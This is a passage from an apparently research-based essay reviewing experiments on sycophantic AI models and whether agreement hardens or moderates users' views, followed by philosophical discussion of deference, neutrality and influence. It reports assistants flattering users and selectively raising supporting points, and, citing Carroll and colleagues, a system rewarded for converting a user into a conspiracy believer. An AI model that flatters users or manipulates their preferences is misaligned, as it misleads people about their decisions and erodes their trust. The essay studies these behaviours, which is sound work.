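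The result on self-ratings conflicts with what Rathje and colleagues found after a political conversation. People in the sycophantic group tended to rate themselves more favourably than the specific people in their lives, but this could be due to chance. Self-flattery may fade by the time of a survey at the end of three weeks, or it may occur only on topics where people take pride in their opinions. With a few hundred people in each group, the study could also have missed an effect of about a tenth of the typical spread in ratings.

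After each session, participants rated how certain they were of their perspective. Those who used the sycophantic assistant were more certain than those who used the challenging one, but not significantly more certain than those who used the balanced one. The challenging assistant may therefore have lowered certainty without the sycophantic one raising it. Over the three weeks, certainty stayed level or declined slightly.

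In one of the earlier studies, people rated the sycophantic assistant higher than the balanced one for giving them confidence and clarity about their next steps. But they were rating the assistant's support, and someone can find an assistant reassuring without becoming surer of their own view.

Ibrahim and colleagues also tested whether agreement turns people against those they are in conflict with, which might have explained the drop in social satisfaction. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, one conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make participants blame the other person more, or take that person's perspective less, than one with the balanced assistant. Cheng and colleagues had found large effects on a related judgement, but they compared agreement with disapproval. The two results could both be true if disapproval changes minds more than endorsement does, or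 if agreement makes people feel more justified without making them think worse of the other person.

The comparison behind these null results isolates affirmation and leaves out much of what a default assistant adds. The sycophantic and balanced assistants could have changed views by similar amounts, so the results do not show that agreeable assistants have no effect on people's views. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary assistant brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it was measurably sycophantic.

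### Which assistant people chose

In the last of the five studies, 500 people had a short conversation with each of the three assistants, in random order and without labels, and picked the one they most wanted to keep talking to. More than half (54.6%) picked the sycophantic assistant, compared with the third expected by chance. The order of the conversations and the topic made no significant difference.

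People who chose the sycophantic assistant were more likely than others to say they chose it because it understood them best. They also found their assistant easier to talk to than people who chose the challenging one did. They were no more likely than others to mention useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. So at least some people associate challenge with objectivity when they can compare assistants side by side, unlike the participants who thought a single disagreeable chatbot was biased.

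Rathje and colleagues also found that people preferred sycophantic chatbots to disagreeable ones. In the study with three assistants, people still preferred the sycophantic one when a balanced one was available. But almost half the participants chose one of the others, and three turns is a short trial for an adviser that someone might use for years.

### Beliefs, attitudes, intentions and preferences

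The outcomes differ in kind as well as in size. A judgement about who was right in a quarrel is at least partly a belief, while wanting to apologize is an intention. Some outcomes, such as intellectual humility, are not clearly either.

| Kind | What researchers measured | Result with a sycophantic assistant | Period covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | Being in the right in a conflict | Stronger than after disapproval | One session |
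| Belief | Being better than average | Stronger after political chats; no difference from a balanced assistant in the long study | One session; three weeks |
| Belief | The other person's blame for a conflict | No difference from a balanced assistant | One conversation |
| Belief or attitude | Certainty about one's perspective on a personal problem | Higher than with a challenging assistant, but no different from a balanced one | Three weeks |
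| Attitude | Extremity and certainty on political issues | Slightly higher | Before and after one conversation |
| Attitude | Satisfaction with social interactions | Slightly lower than with a balanced assistant | Three weeks |
| Intention | Repairing a relationship | Weaker than after disapproval | One session |
| Intention | Acting on the assistant's advice | Stronger than with a balanced or challenging assistant | Three weeks |
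| Preference | Seeking advice from AI or from friends and family | Smaller advantage for friends and family than with a balanced assistant | Three weeks |
| Choice | Which of three assistants to continue with | 54.6% chose the sycophantic one | One session |

Researchers tracked only one preference beyond a single session: where people wanted to get advice. A person who spent three weeks discussing whether to leave her job might become more inclined to ask an assistant about it, but that wouldn't show whether her preference for leaving had grown stronger. None of the outcomes in the table directly measures how strongly people resist changing their minds.

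## Experiments in which ordinary assistants pulled users away from their first leaning

An ordinary assistant can favour a user's side and still leave her less committed to it. Conlon and Schwardmann found this in a set of economic tasks, where people with opposite leanings made more similar choices after talking to a default assistant than after talking to nobody. Agreement still mattered, because a more agreeable version of the assistant did not bring people's choices together. In an experiment on feminism, an assistant with no assigned stance moved opinions in one direction, and a newspaper's simulation suggested that chatbots draw political hardliners towards the centre.

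### Thirty tasks and two assistants

In March 2026, Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 adults in the United States. Each completed ten tasks drawn at random from 30 that other economists had assembled for an earlier study, so the researchers couldn't pick tasks that suited a particular result. The tasks included splitting money between a savings account and a stock fund, estimating a tax bill and naming a price for two bags of coffee. Most involved real money. Seven of the 30 had a correct answer, and the answers to the rest depended at least partly on what the person wanted.

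Each task had four steps:

1. Participants read a description and answered two questions that checked their understanding.
2. They said which of two directions they were leaning in.
3. Depending on random assignment, they went straight to the decision, talked to a default assistant or talked to a more sycophantic one.
4. They made their final choice and rated how sure they were of it.

Every participant went through all three conditions, on different tasks. The chats lasted about three minutes. The default assistant had instructions to hold a friendly conversation and keep replies to about two sentences. The more sycophantic version had one more instruction: "Help them feel confident in the way they're leaning and the reasons they provide." Half of the chats used GPT-4o and half used GPT-5.2. Most chats began with the user's leaning, because a prewritten opening message stated it and only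 14% of users edited that message.

To measure sycophancy, the researchers listed 201 considerations that each favoured one side of a task. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then recorded which ones the assistant raised in each of about 10,000 conversations. Human raters agreed with Claude 79% of the time on a sample, and with each other 73% of the time.

The default assistant raised 63% more supporting than opposing points, so about 62% of its points favoured the user's side. The extra instruction raised that share to 77%. The default assistant was 29 percentage points more likely to raise a given point when that point supported the user's leaning. The merits of a savings account don't depend on who is asking, so this looks like sycophancy. Some of it may have been warranted, though, because a person who leans towards saving may dislike risk, which would make the reasons for avoiding risk more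 relevant to them.

### The calculation for one task

In the dictator game, the participant has $3 and decides how much to send to a stranger. Any amount sent doubles, but there is a 10% chance it gets lost. The participant first says whether they are leaning towards sending a substantial amount or little or nothing.

Suppose that without a chat, people who lean towards sending a substantial amount send $1.80 on average, and the others send $0.80. The polarization of their choices is the difference, $1.00. After a chat with the default assistant, the averages are $1.69 and $0.90, so the assistant has reduced polarization by $0.21, to $0.79.

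Other tasks use hours, percentages or prices. To combine them, the researchers divided every choice by the standard deviation for that task, a measure of how widely choices varied among people who had no chat. Write $U$ for the average choice of people who leaned towards the higher number and $D$ for the average of those who leaned towards the lower one. The change in polarization is then

$$(U_{\text{chat}}-U_{\text{none}})-(D_{\text{chat}}-D_{\text{none}})$$

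Across all 30 tasks, the default assistant lowered $U$ by 0.113 standard deviations and raised $D$ by 0.103, so the gap $U - D$ shrank by 0.113 + 0.103 = 0.216. The dollar amounts above are invented, but they match this result if the standard deviation in the dictator game is $1. Without a chat, the gap was about 1.03 standard deviations, so the default assistant closed roughly a fifth of it.

This measure would detect the pattern in Batista and Griffiths' model, where the average over all users stays constant while users with opposite views drift apart. But it still compares group averages, so some participants may have become more extreme while a larger number moved towards the middle or changed sides.

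### Choices and confidence

The researchers made the same calculation for people's confidence that the best choice was on the side they had first leaned towards. A positive number in the table means the two groups moved further apart.

| Comparison | Change in the gap between choices | Change in the gap in confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant against no chat | −0.22 | −0.07 |
| More sycophantic assistant against no chat | −0.03 | +0.12 |
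| More sycophantic assistant against default | +0.18 | +0.19 |

The more sycophantic assistant had no reliable effect on choices compared with no chat, but it made people surer of their initial leaning. The default assistant's small effect on confidence was not significant after the researchers adjusted for differences between people and between tasks. The two underlying models also responded differently to the extra instruction. The more sycophantic version still narrowed the gap between choices by 0.12 with GPT-4o, but with GPT-5.2 it widened the gap by an estimated 0.05, which could be due to chance.

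The default assistant narrowed the estimated gap between choices in 25 of the 30 tasks, and ten of those results were significant by a lenient standard. The price of coffee was the only task in which the gap widened by that standard. With 30 tasks, one or two such results can occur by chance. But coffee is also one of the clearest matters of taste in the set, and an assistant can tell people little about how much they enjoy it.

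Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the effect holds across many kinds of task. The evidence is strong for the 23 tasks without a correct answer taken together, but weaker for the moral tasks, such as the dictator game. On a slightly different measure, the gap narrowed by 0.07 standard deviations in the moral tasks and 0.16 in the others. The difference between these figures could be due to chance, but so could all of the narrowing in the moral tasks.

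The researchers described the experiment to 249 experts in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, and 82.3% wrongly predicted that a sycophantic assistant would polarize choices. Only six correctly predicted both that the assistant would narrow the gap and that sycophancy itself would work towards widening it. Most of the others who predicted narrowing thought that sycophancy would backfire.

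### Why choices moved closer together

Conlon and Schwardmann think that the assistant's information affected users more than its agreement did. People who lean one way have probably thought of reasons for doing so, and are more likely to have missed reasons against. Suppose a participant wants to keep the $3 because money sent might get lost, a stranger might not be generous in return and she needs it herself. The assistant repeats all three reasons and adds that the two of them would end up with more money in total if she sent some. Three of its four points support her, but only the fourth is new to her, and it favors sending. In the models of rational users discussed earlier, every supporting reply counts as fresh evidence, and an assistant that supported users 62% of the time would push those with different leanings further apart.

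In one published transcript, a participant leaned towards contributing little to a shared fund. The default assistant replied that holding back was tempting, but that everyone would end up with less if everyone did it. It suggested a moderate contribution and worked out several possible payoffs. The participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning talked to the more sycophantic assistant, which encouraged them to trust their instincts. That participant contributed nothing. The first conversation illustrates how an assistant can accept a user's leaning and still give a reason against it, though two conversations don't establish the average effect.

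Several results support this explanation. In tasks with a correct answer, the default assistant reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations. More random choices might have narrowed the gap, but they would not have improved accuracy. The gap narrowed less when the assistant was more sycophantic, so the narrowing does not seem to be a reaction against flattery. The share of supporting points predicted people's choices better than ratings of the assistant's agreement or flattery did. Rathje and colleagues similarly found that facts moved political attitudes more than validation did.

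Extra time to think is harder to rule out as an explanation. People in the control condition went straight to their decision, while the others discussed it for three minutes. The researchers reply that the gap did not narrow more in tasks where people took longer, and that the effect depended on what the assistant wrote. Both findings would still fit this explanation if a few minutes' thought narrowed the gap by a similar amount in every task and agreement from the assistant partly reversed this. A group that wrote about the decision for three minutes without getting a reply would help settle the question. Older experiments by Tesser and his colleagues, though, suggest that thought alone makes attitudes more extreme, which supports the information account.

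The researchers also point out that people became more certain of their decisions after talking to the default assistant. This is weaker evidence, because people can evidently become more certain without receiving better information. In tasks without a correct answer, the more sycophantic assistant raised certainty by 0.19 standard deviations, compared with 0.12 for the default assistant. In tasks with a correct answer, the more sycophantic assistant seemed to reduce errors less than the default did.

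### Other models and what users want

To check whether the default assistant was unusually restrained, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, one for each leaning in each task, to 54 other models from eight companies. Every model gave more points for the user's leaning than against it. About 65% of the models were less sycophantic than the experiment's default assistant, and none was as sycophantic as the version with the extra instruction. They found no clear trend in sycophancy since 2024.

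These were first replies, and the models had almost no information about the users. Jain and colleagues found that an assistant with a memory profile of its user may agree more, so such an assistant could be closer to the more sycophantic version than the comparison suggests.

Companies might also make their assistants more agreeable if users wanted that. After each chat, participants rated the assistant and said whether they would like the same one for a later task, knowing that their choice might determine which one they got. They found the more sycophantic version slightly less useful and less enjoyable, and were 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it again. In the study by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of the participants chose a sycophantic assistant, but the alternatives were a balanced and a challenging assistant. Here the alternative was a default assistant that already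 agreed with users a good deal. Users may like agreement up to roughly the level that current models provide.

The default assistant narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations among people who used AI at least weekly and by 0.10 among the rest, so heavy users did not seem more vulnerable to polarization. Participants wanted the assistant's help most with complex tasks and those with a correct answer, and less with moral ones. They were no more eager to consult it on tasks where it polarized them than on other tasks.

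### A spoken conversation about feminism

We may not learn much about political opinions from choices about a few dollars. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people in the UK rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far), before and after a short task. Some talked aloud with GPT-4o for about ten minutes. The researchers had told the model to maintain one position or the other, or had given it no stance. A control group recorded a short statement of their own views, which partly controls for the effect of speaking.

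Compared with the control group, people who talked to the "not far enough" assistant moved 0.96 points towards its position, and those who talked to the "too far" assistant moved 0.38 points towards its position. The assistant without a stance also moved people, by 0.37 points towards "not far enough", and had more effect on those who disagreed with that view. The researchers estimated that someone three points to the "too far" side of the centre would move by about 0.7 points, while someone equally far to the other side would hardly move, so their opinions would end up closer together.

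Frantzi and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o has a built-in tendency on this topic. They acknowledge that widely accepted arguments for the "too far" position may be scarcer, and that some participants may have given the answer they thought socially acceptable. They studied one topic and one model, which OpenAI has since retired.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classified a conversation as sycophantic if the assistant reinforced the user's opinion or softened its disagreement so much that the opinion went unchallenged. By this standard, 98.2% of conversations with no assigned stance were sycophantic, as were about 87% in each of the other two groups. Users in sycophantic conversations felt more aligned with the assistant and found it more persuasive, but the researchers found no association between sycophancy and opinion change.

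Sycophancy was so common that correlations with it are hard to estimate. If the three groups were about the same size, only around 40 of the 452 conversations were not sycophantic, and perhaps three of those were with the assistant that had no stance. A split this uneven gives about as precise an estimate of a difference as 150 conversations divided evenly. The estimated effect was −0.05 points with a standard error of 0.25, so the data are compatible with effects from about −0.5 to +0.4 points, including some larger than the shift produced by the assistant without a stance.

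The estimate is also weak evidence about hardening, because it measures only whether sycophancy went with movement towards one end of the scale. If sycophancy hardened everyone's views, people on each side would move outwards and the two movements would largely cancel. A better test is whether people who started further from the centre ended up even further out when the conversation was sycophantic. The researchers' estimate for this test went slightly the other way, though this could be chance. This result makes a large hardening effect less likely, but it depends on the same 40 or so conversations.

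Frantzi and colleagues note that even a precise correlation would not establish a cause, because they observed sycophancy instead of assigning it. A combative user might get blunter replies and also be less willing to change their mind. Almost nobody got a sycophancy-free reply from the assistant that had no stance, so the data can't show what removing sycophancy from an ordinary assistant would do.

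### Simulated users in the Financial Times

In *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, a Financial Times article from March 2026, the journalist John Burn-Murdoch argued that chatbots draw people away from extreme positions and towards moderate, expert-aligned ones. In his analysis, xAI's Grok led conversations towards the centre-right, while GPT, Gemini and the Chinese model DeepSeek led them towards the centre-left. He reported that hardliners on both sides moved away from their extremes even when the chatbot knew their politics.

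The users in this analysis were simulated. According to the news site Hvylya, each chatbot repeatedly discussed with them 61 topics from the Cooperative Election Study, a survey of Americans. Half of the simulated users had a persona based on a real respondent's beliefs, and half had no stated political background. Burn-Murdoch matched them to chatbots using YouGov data on which chatbots each party's supporters use.

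In UnHerd (2026), James Rosen-Birch criticizes the way the analysis turned these conversations into changes of opinion. As he describes it, Burn-Murdoch took a weighted average:

$$\text{new opinion} = 0.8 \times \text{user's initial opinion} + 0.2 \times \text{chatbot's reply}$$

On a scale from −100 to 100, a user at 90 who hears a reply at 50 ends at 82. This formula moves the user towards the centre whenever the chatbot is on her side but less extreme than she is, and it can make her more extreme only if the chatbot goes further than she does. The method therefore rules out a possibility suggested by the older studies of corroboration, that a real person may become more extreme because someone milder agrees with her.

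Rosen-Birch also calls the 20% weight arbitrary. Burn-Murdoch supported his method by citing a study of chatbots instructed to persuade people, but Rosen-Birch says the study neither used that method nor found a universal 20% shift. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is better evidence about what chatbots write than about what their users come to believe.

Another simulation seems to contradict it. *AI Pandering* also used language models to play people with different politics, and reports that chatbots moved towards the user's initial view in 60–90% of conversations. Pandering was strongest with the most extreme personas. Yet both results could be correct, because a chatbot can move a long way towards a user and still be more moderate than she is. For example, a chatbot that would normally reply at −10 might shift to 40 for a user at 90. Only an experiment with real people could show whether she would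 take that reply as a moderating influence or as support.

### How both sets of results can be true

Conlon and Schwardmann's results depend heavily on the comparison. Their default assistant brought choices closer together than no chat did. If they had compared only the two assistants, they would have reported that sycophancy widens the gap by 0.18 standard deviations. Cheng and colleagues' comparison, between endorsement and disapproval, was closer to this second kind, and they found large effects on people's sense of being in the right. Across these experiments, people who heard more agreement generally ended up at least as extreme or as certain as people who heard less. Whether an agreeable assistant makes people more extreme or certain than having no assistant seems to depend on what else it tells them.

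In both the political and economic experiments, users' leanings hardened less with the default assistant than with one instructed to agree. Rathje and colleagues found that chatbots instructed to agree made political attitudes slightly more extreme, while the default version had no reliable effect. In the economic tasks, adding the instruction to agree cancelled the narrowing.

In the political experiment, an assistant instructed to agree made attitudes more extreme than no relevant conversation did, but it did not have this effect on choices in the economic experiment. The political chatbots may have had stronger instructions. The topics also differ, since people have usually identified with a side on abortion or gun control for years, while participants in the dictator game had formed a leaning only a minute earlier. In both experiments, instructed agreement made people more certain, which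 a researcher who recorded only choices would have missed.

An assistant has less information to offer in personal conflicts, which Cheng and colleagues studied, because it has only the user's account to go on. In an economic task, it can calculate a payoff or point out a risk while agreeing with the user. Conlon and Schwardmann themselves expect that sycophancy may do more to polarize choices that involve a person's identity or ego.

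The user who is thinking of leaving her job falls somewhere in between. An assistant could tell her some things she didn't know about insurance, taxes and how new businesses usually fail. But she also thinks of herself as a founder, and most of what the assistant knows about her manager comes from her. None of these experiments compared a default assistant with no assistant on a decision like hers.

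### Convergence as an influence

An assistant that moves people's choices closer together has still changed those choices. In tasks with a correct answer, such as a tax estimate, the default assistant brought people nearer to it. The dictator game has no correct answer, so if generous people send 11 cents less after a chat and less generous people send 10 cents more, we can't tell from the amounts alone whether either group has chosen better.

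The gap between the two sides sometimes narrows mainly because one side moves towards the other. In the financial tasks, people who leaned towards the higher number lowered it by 0.17 standard deviations after talking to the default assistant, while those who leaned towards the lower number barely moved. The shift was similarly one-sided in the conversations about feminism. On political questions, the direction of the shift may depend on which company's chatbot people use.

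The reason for a change also matters. One user might invest less in a stock fund because the assistant explained how far it could fall in a year, and that user has learned something useful. Another might invest less because the assistant kept asking how a loss would feel. Both changes would narrow the gap by the same amount.

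## Whether deference can serve as a neutral fallback

An assistant that agrees with everyone can be neutral in that its developer hasn't chosen what users should think. But a neutral fallback also has to leave users' preferences unaffected, and pure deference does not. Deference may still be a reasonable default, since the best arguments for it are about who should decide, and they hold even if agreement changes people.

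### Why leave it to the user

Building an assistant gives a company no special authority on how much a steady income should matter to someone else. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, recount Varshney's complaint that developers pass off their own values as universal and impose them on a global audience. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, write that people can reasonably disagree on political questions and that it is hard to know which view is best. A developer who doesn't know which view is best has some reason not to promote one.

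Users have their own reasons to want a personalized adviser. *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?* (Lang, 2025) compares personalized advisers with advisers built around a fixed creed, such as utilitarianism or Calvinism. It would be odd to pick the Calvinist adviser without already leaning towards Calvinism, so a fixed adviser is of little use to someone who is still working out what she values. A personalized one can start from what she already cares about and take her history into account. Her history matters in a decision like leaving a job, because two people with the same savings may have very different reasons to fear losing them.

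A friend with strong opinions about quitting influences a handful of people. If an assistant with a fixed opinion persuaded one in a hundred of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users, nine million people would move in the same direction. An assistant that agreed with each of them wouldn't push them all the same way. Lang also argues, on safety grounds, that many personalized assistants carry less risk than one central system that nudges everybody. But neither Lang nor Fisher and colleagues measured whether assistants make opinions more uniform, and the evidence that Qiu and colleagues collected from ChatGPT users' messages is preliminary.

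Some people also say they want the decision left to them. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale analysed what 1,500 people in 75 countries had written for an earlier survey, PRISM, which asked them to tell an imaginary AI model how to behave, in two to five sentences. The trait people most often rejected was influencing users, which about 18% opposed and fewer than 1% asked for. Some wrote that AI should "leave the decision to the human".

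Few of them asked for agreement. Truthfulness was the most common request, at 49%, while 10% wanted a variety of viewpoints and 5% wanted obedience. A few did ask for validation, and one wanted answers that matched their religious views. The 18% includes people who objected to political or commercial bias, so the share who specifically wanted to make their own decisions must be smaller. The answers averaged 40 words, so someone who didn't mention a trait may still care about it, and two people who coded a sample agreed only moderately on what the answers meant. Still, wanting to make your own decision is different from wanting the assistant to take your side. The agreeing, balanced and challenging replies to the user who is thinking of leaving her job all leave the decision to her, but only the agreeing reply takes her side.

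The newsletter post *Don't Let AI Choose Your Politics For You* reports a similar gap in people's ratings of political answers. Democrats preferred more left-wing answers and Republicans more right-wing ones, but both liked neutral answers most. The post's author, who did this research with Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer, discloses consulting income from Meta and a16z crypto. The author suspects that people want neutral answers on reflection but agreeable ones in the moment.

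### Favouring no particular view

Political philosophers have mostly discussed the neutrality of the state. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) summarizes John Rawls's distinction between neutrality of procedure, of aim and of effect. Rawls held that nobody could satisfy all three, and that neutrality of effect was impossible because institutions such as schools inevitably influence the social climate. Roughly the same distinctions apply to an assistant, which may favour no particular view, treat all users alike, or leave each user as she would have been without it.

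The strongest case for calling deference neutral is that it favours no particular view, since it follows each user's leaning rather than the developer's. Fisher and colleagues distinguish a single reply from the behaviour of a whole system, and deference is neutral only in the second sense. Each user sees only their own conversation, in which every reply favours the view they already lean toward.

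The rule of deference also reflects values. Fisher and colleagues point out that political neutrality rests on ideas such as tolerance and civility. Deferring to a user means putting her say over her own life ahead of, for instance, making sure she has heard the main risks. Many people would accept that ranking, but a developer who builds it in has taken a position. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale note that social media companies also presented their platforms as neutral intermediaries, although ranking posts required judgements about what to amplify. A feed that shows each person more of what he clicks on defers to him in a way, but it still isn't neutral.

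An assistant can sound deferential and still favor one side, as GPT-4o did when it talked to people about feminism in an experiment by Frantzi and colleagues.

### Treating all users alike

Deference applies the same rule to everyone, but the rule produces different answers to the same question. Fisher and colleagues have names for the two kinds of equal treatment. Under "uniform neutrality", the answer doesn't depend on who is asking:

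$$M(x \mid K) \approx M(x \mid L)$$

Under "reflective neutrality", the system mirrors each user's own bias. Fisher and colleagues named it after the way therapists stay neutral by repeating a patient's thoughts back to them. They rate it well on usefulness, clarity and user control, but lower on fairness and safety because it may reinforce people's biases and reduce their exposure to opposing views. They rate uniform neutrality well on everything except user control.

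Whether an assistant should give everyone the same answer or adapt it to the user depends on the question. Everyone in a district who asks where to register to vote should get the same answer, but a useful recommendation of a candidate depends on what the voter cares about. Deciding whether to leave a job to start a business involves both kinds of question. The share of new businesses that fail within five years is the same however keen the user sounds, while the value of working for herself is partly up to her. An assistant that defers to her on both will choose which facts to tell her based on how enthusiastic she is.

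Applying the same rule to every user can also have very unequal results. Agreement does little harm to a user with a sound plan, but a user with a bad plan may lose her savings. Current models also don't agree with everyone to the same extent, since the Meta researchers found more unwarranted agreement with users who seemed closed to disagreement.

### One hundred users

A neutral fallback also has to leave each user where she would otherwise have been. Imagine 100 users choosing between A and B, each 60% inclined towards A. In their first message, 60 speak in favour of A, while the other 40, thinking of their doubts, speak in favour of B. If the assistant agrees with each user until she is nearly certain, about 60 users move close to 100% and about 40 move close to 0%. The average is still about 60%, as in the model by Batista and Griffiths.

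Yet every user has changed. Sixty have moved up by about 40 points and forty have moved down by about 60, so the average user has moved about 48 points. The forty leaned towards A at first, like everyone else, but mentioned a doubt. The assistant deferred to that doubt, which led them away from their preference and left them convinced of B.

A defender of deference could reply that the same number of people end up choosing A. If a 60% inclination means that someone picks A six times out of ten, about 60 of the 100 would have picked A without the assistant too. But the assistant changes how people respond to new information. Suppose the inclination rests on a belief that A will turn out better, and everyone then learns a fact that halves the odds in A's favour. A user at 60% falls to 43% and now leans towards B, while a user at 99% falls only to 98%. Without the assistant, all 100 would now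 lean towards B, whereas with it, 60 of them would hardly react.

Actual assistants are not this deferential. The default assistant that Conlon and Schwardmann tested narrowed the gap between users, so its effect wasn't neutral either.

### Where the user would have been

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, define influence by comparison with what would have happened without the AI system. Write $\theta$ for a person's cognitive state at a given moment, which includes her preferences, beliefs and emotions, and $\xi^\theta$ for the sequence of states she goes through over time. An AI system that follows a policy $\pi$ influences her if

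$$\mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi) \neq \mathbb{P}(\xi^\theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})$$

where $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. In words, the system influences her if it alters the chances of her thinking and wanting one thing or another later on.

Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that "doing nothing" is hard to define in practice. Without the assistant, the user would still have thought about her job. She might have phoned a friend who quit last year and loves it, or her father, who thinks the idea is mad. She might have searched the web and read twenty success stories by founders, or lain awake going over it alone. An assistant that moved her from 60% to 70% held her back compared with a friend who would have moved her to 80%, but hardened her view compared with a night's sleep that would have left her at 60%.

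Random assignment solves only part of this problem. A researcher still has to decide what people without the assistant will do. Conlon and Schwardmann's control group went straight to the decision, but few people leave a job that way. A more realistic control group would spend a week without the assistant, doing whatever they normally do, and then report whom they had consulted and what they had read. This would show the average effect of having an assistant available, but not the outcome any one user would have reached without it, so a developer couldn't build an assistant that aims for that outcome.

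The baseline may also shift as more people use assistants. The friend may have taken her opinion from a chatbot, and the user may have got out of the habit of calling her. After three weeks with a sycophantic assistant, participants in a study by Ibrahim and colleagues showed a small change of this kind in where they would seek advice.

The way a person's values would have developed without the system isn't especially good either. As Lang points out, advertisers, political campaigns, friends and family already influence what people value. Carroll and colleagues add that a system that always evaluates its actions by the preferences someone would have had without it gives up the chance to help her improve them. Under a stricter rule, which forbids the system to change how her preferences would have developed at all, doing nothing is the only acceptable policy in most of their examples.

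Refusing to answer is the closest an assistant can come to doing nothing. But a user who already leans towards leaving may take a refusal as disapproval, or as permission, much as people took "neutral" replies for approval in the research by Cheng and colleagues. Fisher and colleagues similarly argue that taking no position in politics tends to favour whichever side is already stronger.

### The cafeteria and the conversation

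An older argument about paternalism suggests that no reply can be free of influence. In *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, Sunstein and Thaler (2003) imagine a cafeteria director who notices that customers take more of whatever comes first in the line. She could put first what she thinks is best for them, arrange the food at random, try to make everyone as obese as possible, or give people what she thinks they would choose on their own. Sunstein and Thaler expect opponents of paternalism to favour the last option, which resembles deference, but they object that if customers' choices depend on the order, there is no earlier choice for the director to copy.

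Their main evidence comes from retirement savings. In a study by Madrian and Shea, 49% of employees initially joined a savings plan when they had to sign up for it, compared with 86% when the employer enrolled them automatically and let them opt out. Most of the automatically enrolled employees also kept the default contribution rate of 3%, which fewer than 1% of earlier employees had picked for themselves. An employer could try to avoid influencing employees by requiring everyone to choose. But that also changes how many people enrol and forces a decision on people who would prefer not to make one.

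Sunstein and Thaler note that people are far more likely to agree to a risky medical procedure when they hear that 90% of patients are alive after five years than when they hear that 10% are dead. A doctor has to choose some wording, and so does an assistant, which must also choose which consideration to put first and where to stop. By agreeing with a user, an assistant can even appear to defer to a view that its own question helped create. For example, a user deciding whether to leave her job to start a business may say she leans towards leaving if the assistant first asks what she would enjoy about running it, but towards staying if it asks what she would miss about her colleagues.

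Software can easily randomize the order, so that half of all users see the reasons for leaving first and half see the reasons for staying first. This would remove any tilt across users as a group, but each user would still see the reasons in one order and be influenced by it. As with the 100 users, the average could stay constant while individuals changed.

In other respects, a conversation is unlike a cafeteria or a savings plan. Defaults are powerful because people who do nothing get the default, but a user who closes the chat and does nothing still has her job, whatever the assistant said. (This would be different if the assistant could act for her and sent the resignation letter unless she stopped it.) A user can also ask for the assistant's reasons, dispute them and request the other side, which she can't do with the layout of a cafeteria. However, an employee can see from her payslip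 that she is in the savings plan and leave it, whereas a user whose confidence has risen from 60% to 75% may not realize that the assistant influenced her, and so may not know there is anything to opt out of.

Sunstein and Thaler conclude that planners should guide people towards what is good for them while leaving them free to refuse. The fact that some influence is unavoidable isn't enough to support this conclusion, because how much influence to exert, and what kind, is still a choice. An assistant doesn't have to praise a business plan in the way that a cafeteria has to put its dishes in some order. Fisher and colleagues base their proposals on Joseph Raz's remark that neutrality can be a matter of degree.

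The fact that every reply influences the user does not by itself justify deference, because some influences are more acceptable than others. Suppose a user is considering leaving her job. One reply tells her she would lose her health insurance, and another praises her courage because she sounded keen. Both might shift her view by the same amount. She can check the fact about insurance, and she would probably want to know it even though it makes leaving less attractive. The praise gives her nothing to check, and she would have received it even if her plan were worse.

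### Which preference the assistant should defer to

Even an assistant that had no influence on users would have to decide which of their preferences to follow. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to help her eat better, telling it to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore that instruction and order fast food. The assistant cannot defer to both her earlier and her present preferences.

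Carroll and colleagues compare eight rules for such cases. The table applies five of them to Alice.

| Preference that counts | What it means for Alice | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The one she started with | Refuse to order the food | Ignores a real change of mind |
| The one she holds at each moment | Order the food | Rewards a system for making her easier to please |
| The one she ends up with | Do whatever she will approve of in the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing |
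| The one she would have had without AI | Guess how she would have changed | Gives up on improving her preferences |
| Every one she could come to hold | Act only if all of them prefer it to doing nothing | Often permits nothing |

Carroll and colleagues show that training a system to satisfy the preferences a user holds at each moment, which seem the natural ones for a deferential assistant to follow, can reward it for changing those preferences. In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first one the system shows him is worth −100 points by his own standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who values each later one at +100. The total is positive from the third one on, so the system's best strategy is to convert him. His original objection lowers the total by only 100 points, because the total counts only how satisfied he is at each moment.

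Deferring to a user's initial preferences has a different problem, which is that it may entrench them. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot that learns what its user, Charlie, wants at the outset and is then trained to provide it. If Charlie initially endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have questioned them on his own. Asking him again later may not help, because by then he may sincerely endorse them. Carroll and colleagues call this entrenchment "reward lock-in", and Qiu and colleagues fear something similar for whole societies.

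The most cautious of the eight rules allows a system to act only if the result is at least as good as doing nothing by the standards of every cognitive state the person could reach:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta$$

$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is how good the policy's results are expected to be, as judged from state $\theta$. Suppose three possible versions of the user rate a month of encouragement against no assistant: the present one, the one she would become after that month, and the one who would have listened to her father. If their ratings are +5, +20 and −10, the encouragement fails the test. A plain account of the insurance costs, rated +2, +1 and +6, passes. These invented scores show how a rule could permit some influence without anyone having to pick the correct version of her.

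Carroll and colleagues find that each of the eight rules either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. Their examples are deliberately simple and assume that the system knows a person's possible preferences and how they change, so they show that each rule can fail but don't measure how often it would. The mathematics also can't be used to decide which influences are legitimate, because the same numbers can describe very different situations. If the example about conspiracy theories were instead about piano lessons that a child hates at first and later loves, many people would approve of the change.

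### Dropping anchor or chasing the horizon

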